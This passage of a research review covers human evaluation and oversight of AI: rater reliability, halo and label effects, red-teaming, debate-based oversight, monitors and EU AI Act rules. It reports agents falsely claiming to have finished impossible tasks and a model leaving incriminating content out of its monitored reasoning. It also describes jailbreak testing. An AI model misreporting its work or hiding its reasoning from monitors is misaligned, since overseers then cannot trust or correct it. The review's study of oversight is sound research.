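The count of 18 out of 21 is also harder to interpret because three of the components are faults, such as dismissing someone's emotions or turning the conversation to oneself. A high score on those is a harsh judgment. Crowdworkers who used the upper part of every scale would produce much the same count as crowdworkers who judged generously.

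The experts' stricter ratings were not necessarily more accurate. For one set of conversations, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had received the support. On six of the nine components rated for that set, the crowdworkers came closer to the recipients' ratings than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Recipients are better placed than communication scholars to judge whether a reply made them feel understood. However, Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both have inflated their scores out of politeness.

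### Experts who disagree with one another

Replacing lay raters with experts would give developers a more consistent standard only if the experts shared one. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists did not know which model wrote each reply. They scored each reply out of 5 on eight scales, including correctness, empathy and potential for harm. They first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales together, practising on examples and discussing their disagreements.

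The psychiatrists still disagreed a great deal. The intraclass correlation here estimates how much of the variation in one psychiatrist's scores reflects real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually treat values below 0.40 as poor.

| Quality | Reliability of one psychiatrist's score |
|---|---|
| Boundaries (being clear about an AI's limits) | 0.087 |
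| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 0.256 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 0.295 |

Averaging several experts helps, but it takes a lot of them. The standard formula for the reliability of an average implies that a developer would need about 12 such psychiatrists to bring the empathy scores up to 0.75, which the researchers' guideline calls excellent. (With three, it was 0.435.)

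In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their scores. One first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was lenient if it could not. Another worried about replies that were safe but "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The third thought a reply had to suit people in very different circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the model explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a 2 for boundaries. When the first psychiatrist gave a reply 4 for boundaries, the third nearly always gave it 2.

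The second psychiatrist considered warmth part of a reply's purpose. A distressed person who gives up on a cold chatbot may not look for help elsewhere. An expert who marks down a cold reply for this reason is not confusing tone with accuracy, but her scores will still push a model towards warmth. The average empathy scores of the most and least generous psychiatrists differed by 1.24 points out of 5, so a developer's choice of expert could affect the result more than many changes of wording.

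One result does look like a halo effect. The second psychiatrist's scores for empathy and for boundaries correlated at 0.90, though one quality concerns compassion and the other concerns honesty about what an AI is. The replies themselves can't account for this, because the first psychiatrist's scores for the same replies correlated at only 0.40. (The third's had almost no correlation, as expected when nearly all of the boundary scores were 2.) The second psychiatrist may sincerely believe that caring replies respect boundaries and cold ones do not, or a warm impression may have influenced both scores. Jafari and colleagues found a similar correlation (0.91) across all three psychiatrists between scores for the severity and likelihood of harm. They conclude that experts relied on an overall sense of risk instead of judging each quality separately.

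This study shows that experts may not agree on a sensitive reply, even after training with a shared rubric. The researchers did not vary tone, and they included no lay raters, so the study cannot show whether experts are more or less consistent than other people.

### When professionals preferred the chatbot

In two well-known comparisons, professionals preferred polished, supportive advice from AI to plainer advice from human beings. This suggests that professional experience may not make people sceptical of such a manner.

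*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with two Reddit comments on each of 50 posts from a self-discipline forum: the most popular comment and another highly rated one. The raters were people who advise others at work, such as teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and human resources staff, and they did not know who had written what. They ranked the models' advice above even the most popular comments, rated it more effective and warmer, and said they would be more willing to return to its author. The models' lead grew when the raters considered long-term benefit.

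Raters more readily recognised the models' advice as AI writing, but still preferred it. GPT-4o also beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. In a second study, a model revised advice under expert guidance. The revisions made the advice less sycophantic, but raters did not consistently like it more.

These results don't justify concluding that experts fall for flattery. The raters noticed sycophancy when the researchers asked about it, and the advice may have been good. There is no reference answer for how to stop putting off homework, so the advice can't be checked against one. The paper calls its raters experts but concedes that they "may not technically be". It also has no lay group to compare them with, because the Reddit users who had voted for the comments never saw the models' advice.

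Ayers and colleagues (2023) found much the same in medicine. Licensed health professionals compared ChatGPT's and doctors' replies to 195 questions posted on a public forum. They preferred ChatGPT's in nearly four-fifths of their evaluations, and rated them higher for both quality and empathy. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would a model whose replies were both better and kinder. ChatGPT's replies were also about four times as long, averaging 211 words compared with 52. The doctors were volunteers writing brief forum replies, which are a poor guide to how doctors answer patients in a consultation.

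The evaluators, who were also co-authors of the paper, did not separately check the replies for accuracy or invented facts. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, add that the study used only experts' judgements and left out the public, who would be reading the advice. The study therefore can't show whether lay readers would have been more or less impressed than the professionals.

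A much older experiment seems to show experts being won over by manner alone. In *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly introduced an actor as an authority on applying game theory to medical education. He was charming and funny, and deliberately said almost nothing of substance. The 55 people who heard or watched him included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators, and most of their ratings were favourable.

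However, the lecture was on game theory, which was outside the audience's expertise, so even the psychiatrists were effectively lay raters. The researchers also had no dull version of the lecture for comparison, so politeness or the wording of the questionnaire may partly explain the ratings. Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original film to students, who also enjoyed it but did not believe they had learned much. "Dr. Fox" is better evidence that professionals enjoy a good performer than that a performer can make them believe nonsense.

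### Changing the label instead of the tone

Some researchers have varied what experts are told about an answer's source. A label such as "written by AI" is a claim about authorship rather than a tone cue, and a reader may have good reasons to act on it. These experiments still test part of the assumption that experts judge content alone, because experts who judge identical text differently depending on its label are responding to something other than the text.

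Shekar and colleagues collected 150 medical questions and doctors' answers to them from an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Three physicians who knew which answers came from the AI rated those lower than the doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians did not know the source, and their ratings of the AI's and doctors' answers did not differ significantly.

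The physicians who knew the source of the answers and those who did not were different people, and the paper does not report assigning them to groups at random. A stricter group would have marked down doctors and AI alike, so strictness alone does not explain the result. But the three who knew the source had also rated the AI answers in an earlier round, before they saw the doctors' answers. The p-values look overwhelming because they are based on 150 answers of each kind, but they are weak evidence about physicians in general because only nine took part.

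Labels also affected lay people's ratings in some cases. In a separate experiment, 100 lay participants trusted accurate AI answers more when a label attributed them to a doctor, but the label had no detectable effect on their trust in inaccurate answers. Because the physicians rated accuracy and the lay participants rated trustworthiness, the results do not show which group the labels affected more.

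The same paper offers some support for the claim that experts catch more errors. With no label, lay participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones to be valid, a d′ of only about 0.5. However, physicians' verdicts determined which answers counted as accurate, so lay participants who disagreed with them were wrong by definition. The endorsement study has the same problem. To show that experts catch more errors, researchers need an answer key that does not consist of experts' opinions of the same answers.

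In *Do as AI Say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues gave 265 physicians chest X-rays and diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. About half were radiologists, and the rest were internal or emergency medicine physicians with less experience of reading X-rays. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but the other physicians did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses worse regardless of its supposed source.

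The radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice did not protect them from bad advice, so sceptical experts may not make safe overseers. A radiologist can rate a piece of advice poorly and still let it narrow what she looks for in the image. Conversely, an expert who enjoys an answer's warm tone and rates it highly may still check it properly.

In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested how author labels affect people's judgments of reasoning, where specialist knowledge matters less. They showed 505 American adults 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as the claim that a custom must be right because it is old. Some participants were told that all the comments came from a particular kind of author, and the rest were told nothing about who wrote them. Every group saw the same comments.

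| Supposed author | Average rating of flawed comments for logical accuracy (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| A human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| A human | 3.35 |
| An AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| An AI | 2.53 |
| Not stated | 2.40 |

Sound comments got similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84, so a human byline cut the gap between sound and flawed comments from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. Because the byline didn't also raise ratings of sound comments, it seems to have made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad rather than more generous in general. That is more serious than the threshold shift that warmth seemed to produce in *The Decision to Verify*.

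Nahar and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may not be enough to prevent the bias. Of their 505 participants, 218 described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, and the effect of the labels remained when the researchers adjusted for AI expertise. However, this adjustment only rules out differences in expertise between the groups as the cause of the effect. It doesn't show whether experts resisted the labels better, and the paper doesn't report how the size of the effect differed between people with more and less expertise. Knowing a lot about AI also doesn't train people to spot fallacies such as the slippery slope.

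### Why experts might differ

The most obvious reason to expect experts to resist tone is that they know the subject. Someone who knows the correct dose doesn't need to guess it from the wording, so Nisbett and Wilson's weak halo effect should not arise. If this is right, experts should resist tone in their own field but be as easily swayed as anyone else outside it, which fits the psychiatrists who enjoyed Dr. Fox's lecture. They should also resist it less when there is no agreed correct answer, as in replies to distressed people. Knowledge does not protect against the strong halo effect, which can occur even in people who know enough to judge for themselves.

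Expertise helps only if raters take the time to use it. In the experiment with labelled comments, participants who believed the author was human finished the whole task in about 25 minutes instead of 28, possibly because they felt less need to scrutinise what they were reading. Studies often give experts better pay, fewer items or more time than crowdworkers, and any of these could be mistaken for an effect of expertise. More time does not guarantee accuracy, though. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators spent as long on the models' outputs after training as before, or slightly longer, but accepted more of the wrong ones.

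The effects of expertise and training in the rubric are hard to tell apart, because a study's experts have often had both. Kumar and colleagues gave their communication experts little or no training in the questions, and the experts still agreed with one another moderately well, with a median kappa of 0.58. The crowdworkers had an hour of training for one of the four sets of questions, but even there they matched the experts less well than the experts matched each other. On whether the helper had explored the other person's feelings, for instance, agreement was 0.51 between crowdworkers and experts, but at least 0.74 between any two experts. This suggests that expertise matters more than training. However, the three psychiatrists, who had both expertise and 90 minutes of training, did worse than one would expect from either result.

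A simple checklist may help lay raters more than a course would. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers who first went through a list of possible errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. A study that gives experts a checklist but asks lay raters for a general impression may therefore measure the effect of the checklist rather than of expertise.

Experts also have their own preferences. A psychiatrist may value warmth because she has seen patients leave treatment, while a surgeon may want the same reply to state the risks in the first line. These preferences don't show how much tone affects an expert's judgment of accuracy. To measure that, researchers have to ask about accuracy and overall quality separately, preferably accuracy first.

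### An experiment that could settle it

Suppose researchers give pharmacists and tax accountants the same questions, half about medicines and half about tax. Each person is then an expert on one half and a lay rater on the other. If both groups are swayed less by tone in their own field, the cause is unlikely to be intelligence, diligence or pay, since the same people were swayed more in the other field.

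Every question would need a right and a wrong answer, checked against a published source rather than the opinions of the participants' colleagues. Each answer would have neutral, warm, assertive and apologetic versions with the same facts, and each participant would see only one of them. Participants would get the same time, instructions and payment for both subjects, and would not be told where the answers came from. They would first say whether the answer was correct and how sure they were, then how much they liked it.

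The researchers could then calculate, for each field, how far each tone moved people's threshold and whether it changed their d′. Equal shifts in both fields would mean that knowledge helps experts catch errors without making them less susceptible to tone. A smaller shift in the participants' own field would be the first direct sign of resistance to tone. The result might well differ between tones, because an admission of doubt, unlike a compliment, can be informative.

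Such experiments may be rare because they need so many participants. If half of the participants are experts and half are lay people, the difference between the two groups' susceptibility has twice the standard error of their average susceptibility. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many participants, and detecting one half that size takes 16 times as many. *The Decision to Verify* used 199 people and only just detected an effect of warmth on the acceptance of wrong answers, so detecting a difference half as large as that effect would take about 3,200 people, 1,600 of them experts. Having each person rate both subjects would reduce this number considerably, because everyone would serve as their own comparison, but researchers would still need far more pharmacists than the two, three or nine specialists who rated answers in some of the studies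 above.

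## Red-teaming and human review of AI systems

Developers use specialists, outsourced testers and members of the public to look for faults in their models before release. They also have staff who monitor the models in use and can stop them.

### Who tests, and what they read

*Organization Matters* (2025) is an interview study of red-teamers, including company staff, outsourced testers and university researchers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by who took part and what they did. Some used professional red-teamers or subject experts, and others used crowdworkers. Far more exercises had people write the attacks than evaluate the results. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public can find failures that experts would not anticipate, for instance in other languages and cultures.

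More than 400 external testers and experts spent over 9,000 hours testing GPT-5, released in August 2025, according to OpenAI figures quoted by CyberScoop. That averages roughly 20 hours each, but doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single conversation. The testers focused on topics such as violent attack planning and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Later that year, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to distress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes red-teaming aimed at advanced cybersecurity and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The UK's AI Security Institute separately tested that model's cyber safeguards.

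Chatbot testers read conversations. Other testers attack a finished product, including the software around the model, as Microsoft's staff did in the work described in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). With agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, the record of actions matters more than the closing message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests that score a model's actions as well as its final response. When staff use Astra inside the company, an automated monitor reads every step, including the model's written reasoning, and pages people who can halt the task, who presumably have far less time than a red-teamer.

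Language models now do much of the scoring of AI answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that human reviewers agreed with an automated fact-checker on 75% of claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the fact-checker tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. Human reviewers miss errors even when no one is deliberately trying to win them over.

### How long a tester keeps probing

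A model can refuse a dangerous request many times and then comply. OpenAI accounts for this when it runs automated attackers against Astra. With a budget of 50 attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, 50 attempts would expose the fault 64% of the time, and 25 would expose it 40%.

A human tester usually has to decide when to stop testing a model. A polite refusal with a sensible reason might persuade her that the model is sound and lead her to move on after, say, 25 attempts. This is an inference from studies of users and raters, who sometimes found answers more acceptable when the wording was warm or assertive.

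The nearest evidence on stopping comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which judges questioned two opposing advisers and chose when to end the session, with a small penalty for each extra round. In 33% of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing her mind. So stopping early is associated with mistakes, but the researchers did not vary anyone's tone. A tester can avoid relying on her impression of when she has done enough by fixing the number of attempts in advance.

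### How severe a failure seems after an apology

If a model gives a tester instructions for making a poison and then says it is deeply sorry, the apology does not make the instructions less harmful. At most, it bears on whether the model will do it again. A tester who has to give one score for severity may mix the harm of the answer with the likelihood of a repeat.

Reviewers' judgements can affect how a developer treats a failure. In one test of sexual content, a GPT-5 model did worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI researchers read the outputs and concluded that they broke policy but were low severity.

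The apology experiments described earlier did not measure raters' scores, so it is also an inference that an apology would lower a severity score. An apology could even make a failure look worse. The Replit agent's claim to have panicked, for example, might alarm a reviewer more than a plain error report.

### Checking the work or accepting the account

An agent often ends a task with a summary of what it did, and reading the summary is much quicker than checking the work. To measure how often these summaries were false, OpenAI gave models tasks they could not complete. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, such as those claiming to have finished the task.

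| Obstacle | OpenAI o3 | GPT-5 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with something essential missing | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Question about an image that was not there | 87% | 9% |

These tasks were impossible by design, so the rates will be lower in ordinary work. The improvement is large, but when false reports are rare, reviewers get little practice at spotting them and have less reason to look for them.

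Studies of users, rather than reviewers, have directly tested whether tone changes how much people check. Warmth had no clear effect in *The Decision to Verify*, and neither did first-person doubt in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. A pleasant account therefore probably does not stop reviewers from checking, though it may affect how they weigh what they find. Checking does not always help, since the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues ran their own tests and still passed many faulty programs.

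### One adviser or two

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in "consultancy", a set-up from research on overseeing AI. The judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer, and the researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In "debate", two advisers argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one.

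Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. The judges could not read the stories, but the advisers could, and a tool marked which of the advisers' quotations were genuine. The advisers were copies of GPT-4 Turbo that drafted each argument 16 times and used the draft another model rated most persuasive. A lone adviser was allowed as many words as two debaters combined. The 21 judges gave 953 verdicts in the main test.

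Michael and colleagues had used similar stories, with human advisers who came mostly from a university debating team. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19 and chose judges with mainstream or sceptical views. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half of their judges started with a false belief about the topic.

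| Experiment | Advisers | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61% before consultancy, 63% before debate | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% before consultancy, 41% before debate | 49% | 58% |

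The gap between one adviser and two is close to ten points in every comparison, but the evidence is less consistent than those similar gaps suggest. The gap in the last row could easily be due to chance, because the two groups had only about 80 and 90 people. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the adviser and found no difference between consultancy and debate.

A lone adviser helped Khan's judges because they knew nothing about the story, and even a one-sided selection of genuine quotations gave them some information. Rahman's judges already had opinions about COVID-19. The figures below for Rahman's judges are calculated from the paper's results.

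| | Adviser argued for the right answer | Adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judges right before the session | 62% | 61% |
| Judges right afterwards | 84% | 37% |

Judges moved towards whatever the adviser argued. In signal detection terms, their discrimination (d′) rose only slightly, from about 0.58 to 0.67, while their threshold moved about 0.6 standard deviations towards agreeing with the adviser. That is nearly twice the shift assumed for warmth in the first section's example. The calculation is rough because 68 people produced all the sessions in both conditions. When the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer in only 49% of sessions.

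Most deployed systems are wrong much less than half the time, but review of this quality would not help them much either. If 10 of 100 answers were wrong, judges with these rates would reject about 14 of the 90 right answers and stop only about four of the 10 wrong ones.

Real models also choose their own answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look worse than it is. But in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), where the judges were also language models, letting advisers choose their answers had mixed results. Judges did well when the adviser chose the right answer, but when it chose a wrong one, they did worse than when researchers had assigned the wrong answer. A model's own mistakes may be more convincing than wrong answers it is told to defend.

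### Why an opposing voice helps

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts. In 74% of the errors with a lone adviser, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from the adviser, which quoted lines that supported its answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. When the judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, the judge could not tell whether none existed or the adviser was withholding it. An opponent who had read the same story could have quoted that evidence.

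Only 14% of those mistakes involved a judge going along with a wrong adviser who had offered no plausible evidence. This counts against the idea that people in this position are misled mainly by a confident manner. Missing information was a bigger problem, and it would also have affected a reviewer who was immune to tone.

Adding a second adviser who argues the opposite side may also reduce the effect of tone, because polish favours neither adviser if both are equally polished. This is an inference, since none of these experiments varied tone. It is consistent with a result from language models acting as judges, in which selecting more persuasive arguments made the judges less accurate with one adviser and more accurate with two.

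The opponent has to be competent. In 67% of the mistakes made after debates, the adviser on the right side had chosen poor quotations.

### Safeguards in review

Reviewers can look at the log, the changed files and the test results first, write down a provisional verdict, and then read the model's explanation. If the explanation changes their verdict, they can identify which fact changed it. The log should come from the tools the agent used, because a log written by the model is just a longer version of its explanation. The model's written reasoning calls for the same caution, since OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Explanations are still worth reading because they can include doubts that the tests did not cover.

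Severity criteria work best if a team sets them before testing begins. They might cover what the output would enable someone to do, how many people it could hurt and whether anyone can undo the damage. Reviewers would then give credit for an action that limited the damage but not for an apology. OpenAI similarly scores replies to its multi-turn attackers by whether the replies could meaningfully help with the harmful request. However, criteria alone won't produce agreement. The three psychiatrists used the same rubric and still disagreed.

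A second reviewer who has not spoken with the system has no rapport with it. She should start from the log and the output, because reading the whole conversation would expose her to the same charm. No experiment described here tests such a reviewer, but several show the value of independent verdicts. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six people's verdicts on a debate and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Carro and colleagues found a smaller gain, from about 61% for individual judges to 65% for a weighted vote. Letting judges discuss the question after a debate added nothing. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before they talk to each other.

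Pooling verdicts works less well when all the reviewers are missing the same evidence. When a language model judged with only one adviser, taking the majority of its repeated verdicts slightly lowered accuracy. It may be more useful to ask the second reviewer to argue for rejection, which gives the first reviewer something closer to an opposing adviser.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 covers people who oversee high-risk systems in use, not a developer's red-teamers. It calls for them to stay aware of over-reliance, known as automation bias. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats consultancy experiments as a setting that can induce this bias.

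The requirement does not apply yet. High-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the sector-specific laws in Annex I.

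Knowing that they could be misled may not help reviewers much if they have no access to evidence. In an experiment by Michael and colleagues, participants took turns as judges and advisers, so they knew that a lone adviser might be arguing for the wrong answer. They still reached the wrong verdict 26% of the time. An overseer who knows about automation bias but sees only the system's own account is not in a much better position.

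## Whether warmth is part of a good answer

Reviewers who follow the safeguards discount a friendly manner. That suits code review, but a chatbot that answers a grieving person coldly has given a bad answer, even if every word is true. Designers of rating schemes have to decide how much warmth should count. One view is that warmth is part of quality and should earn marks like any other part. Another is that it should earn none when a rating certifies that an answer is true or safe. A compromise is to score warmth separately and weight it according to the task.

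Three requests are good tests of these views because the person who benefits from an answer's warmth is not always the one who rates the answer or is harmed by its mistakes.

| Request | Who benefits from warmth | Who might give the rating | Who suffers from a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bereaved user asks for comfort | The user | The user, or a crowdworker reading the conversation | The user |
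| A patient asks about a drug dose | The patient | The patient, or a pharmacist | The patient |
| An AI agent submits code for approval | The reviewer, slightly | The reviewer | People who use the software |

The bereaved user is the best judge of whether a reply comforted her. The patient can say whether an answer reassured her, but she probably can't tell whether the dose was right, since she had to ask. The reviewer can judge the code, but if a pleasant summary sways him, he may approve a bug that affects other people.

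### Why warmth might deserve marks

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version gives the example of a user whose father died the year before and whose friends seem tired of hearing about it (OpenAI, 2025). The recommended reply says that grief often lasts longer than people expect, suggests a support group or a project in the father's memory, and offers to listen. The rejected reply says the friends probably are tired of it and concludes that "you either keep dwelling on it or you move forward".

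A rater who checked only facts would have little reason to prefer either reply. A rater who gave marks for "I'm so sorry" would also miss the difference, because both replies open with almost the same words of sympathy. Most of the better reply's kindness comes after that opening.

For the patient, the argument for warmth is that it could improve results. Good advice doesn't help her if she misunderstands it or if its tone puts her off acting on it. Evidence that patients do better with empathic doctors would only partly support this argument, because a kind doctor may also take longer, ask more questions and hear about a symptom that a brusque colleague would miss. Sympathetic wording from a chatbot brings those benefits only if it leads the patient to say more and the chatbot uses what she says.

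Persuading patients to follow advice is also good only if the advice is right. Suppose that kind wording makes people more likely to take whatever dose a chatbot recommends, and that taking a wrong dose does 20 times as much harm as taking a right one does good. The wording then does more good than harm only if the chatbot is right more than about 95% of the time. This threshold is the same however many extra people the wording persuades, because the number affects the good and the harm equally. Wording that helps patients understand the dose is less risky than wording that only makes them trust it.

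People may also like friendly answers, and that preference deserves some weight even if friendliness does nothing for their health. Roth, in *ChatGPT will now let you pick how nice it is*, reports that users can ask for more or less warmth and enthusiasm, or keep the default. A very enthusiastic answer is worse for someone who has chosen "less". To respect users' preferences, a rater therefore needs to know what each user wanted and can't score every friendly answer higher.

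None of this gives a code reviewer much reason to reward warmth. Even the 2025 Spec, which strongly encouraged warmth elsewhere, said that the model should by default sound like a colleague rather than a close friend, and that one apology per context was enough. A reviewer who enjoys working with a pleasant agent can say so in a product survey, but his approval of the code is meant to show other people that it works.

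### What the developers have written

An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In the October 2025 version of the spec, a section called "Be warm" said the model should be friendly in a frank and genuine way, without saccharine language or "therapy speak". This was a guideline, a weak default that the model could set aside when the context called for something else.

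OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now rests on five values, one of which is care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on.

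The same update removed most of the detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the company's reasoning that style should fit each user's preferences, which vary with language, culture and personality, and that the model should infer them from the user's own comments and context. This respects users' choices more than a standing instruction to be warm, but it relies on the kind of feedback that helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. As a partial safeguard, the new Spec allows users to ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one merely because they seem likely to enjoy hearing it.

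In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI cut too much from the document. He compared the two versions and found that the company had removed or shortened passages on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity. He thinks these qualities were never matters of style and that OpenAI should have given them more prominence.

He also contrasts the Spec with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. He reads the Spec as principles and rules for action, and the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue. If kindness is a character trait, scoring single answers for friendly wording is a poor way to measure it. A kind adviser sometimes has to give unwelcome news, so a better test would be whether the model does so when the user needs it.

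Mowshowitz has a point, but the definition of care includes more of what he values than the phrase "style guidance" suggests. It also applies differently in the three cases. Care for the bereaved user means noticing her circumstances, which will usually call for warm wording. For the patient, it includes the professional norm of not guessing. In one example from 2025, a user shows a blurred photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI wanted the model to ask for the drug's name, not to say that it looked like ibuprofen. For the code reviewer, care mostly means code that works.

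These documents state what a company wants, which is weak evidence of what its models do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. A default for the model also doesn't settle what a rater should reward, because a company can want its chatbot to be kind and still tell the pharmacist who checks its doses to ignore the kindness.

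### Why some ratings should leave warmth out

When a pharmacist approves an answer about a dose, the patient takes the approval to mean that the dose is safe. If the pharmacist also gave credit for a considerate tone, the patient cannot tell how much of the approval rests on the dose. The same problem arises when a reviewer approves code. It exists even if warmth has never led anyone to overlook an error, because a single mark covers both accuracy and tone.

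The evidence is weaker for the common further claim that warmth makes errors harder to notice. The result in *The Decision to Verify* was barely significant and may only reflect a greater readiness to accept any answer. Assertive wording and invented evidence had larger effects on error detection. A rule that excluded friendliness but let raters reward an authoritative tone would therefore fail to address the better-documented danger.

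OpenAI already scores replies to simulated attackers by the harm they could enable, not by their politeness. Such a rule would be absurd for the bereaved user, because her request leaves little to check. A checker could confirm a helpline's number or correct a claim about how long grief lasts, but would otherwise give the harsh reply and the kind one the same mark.

Safety is also hard to separate from tone. One psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues feared that a cold reply could drive a distressed person away, and a safety rating that ignores tone would miss that harm. People who want to exclude warmth can reply that raters should record the risk of the user leaving, not how pleasant the prose is. That is sensible, but it means raters sometimes have to consider tone to judge safety.

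### Separate scores in a cancer app

Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) give an example of separate scoring in *COACH meets QUORUM*. They studied a Dutch diary app in which cancer patients and survivors record their sleep, mood and activities. A program based on GPT-4o looked for patterns in the diary and combined them with material from kanker.nl, a cancer information site, to give lifestyle advice. It was instructed to use an empathic tone.

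Ng and colleagues argue that no single group can judge such advice, so they had three groups assess different things. Nineteen users said whether the advice fitted their situation, whether they would follow it, and whether its tone and length were right. Six cancer information specialists from kanker.nl scored 50 answers for correctness, tone and length, with two specialists scoring each answer. Two of the developers checked claims in a sample of answers against the diaries and the source material.

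| Quality | Users' average (out of 5) | Experts' average (out of 5) | Agreement between experts (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | not asked | 4.02 | 0.602 |
| Length | 4.16 | 4.00 | 0.272 |
| Tone | 4.32 | 3.73 | 0.150 |

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The experts agreed moderately about correctness and hardly at all about tone. The tone scores varied almost as much as the correctness scores (standard deviations of 0.75 and 0.84), so the low agreement about tone is unlikely to come from experts giving nearly the same score to everything.

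Even so, the experts had reasons for their tone scores. About a quarter of their 79 remarks criticised the tone or language, calling the advice too condescending, too direct or unsympathetic. Some disliked the exclamation marks, commands and motivational phrases. These are specific faults that a developer could act on. A writer might use some of these devices to sound encouraging, but some specialists found the text unsympathetic even though it was written under an instruction to be empathic.

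Tone therefore seems to be a real quality that one or two raters measure very badly. If alpha is treated as the reliability of a single expert's score, the standard formula for averages implies that a developer would need to average scores from about 17 experts to reach a reliability of 0.75 for tone, but from only two for correctness.

More experts would help only if there were a right tone for them to agree on. If people want different things, an average over 17 experts would not show what a particular user wants, and the developer should ask the user. The users' remarks offer some support for this. One answer advised turning to friends and family, which sounds caring, but an expert reading only the answer could not have known that this user found social activities tiring and felt like a burden to people.

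However, the experts may have been speaking for patients unlike the users who took part. In 22 remarks, experts said the Dutch was too difficult, but users reported no such trouble, and Ng and colleagues suspect that their sample was better educated than most patients. The two groups also scored different sets of answers, so the 0.59-point gap on tone is only a rough comparison.

The study does not show whether the pleasant tone hid mistakes. The developers found that 21% of the claims they checked about users' diaries did not match the data, and users' scores and remarks gave little sign of these errors. But nobody had asked users to check facts, and there was no plainly worded version for comparison. Users' stated willingness to follow the advice (3.90 out of 5) is also weak evidence that warmth helps, because Ng and colleagues did not measure what people did afterwards.

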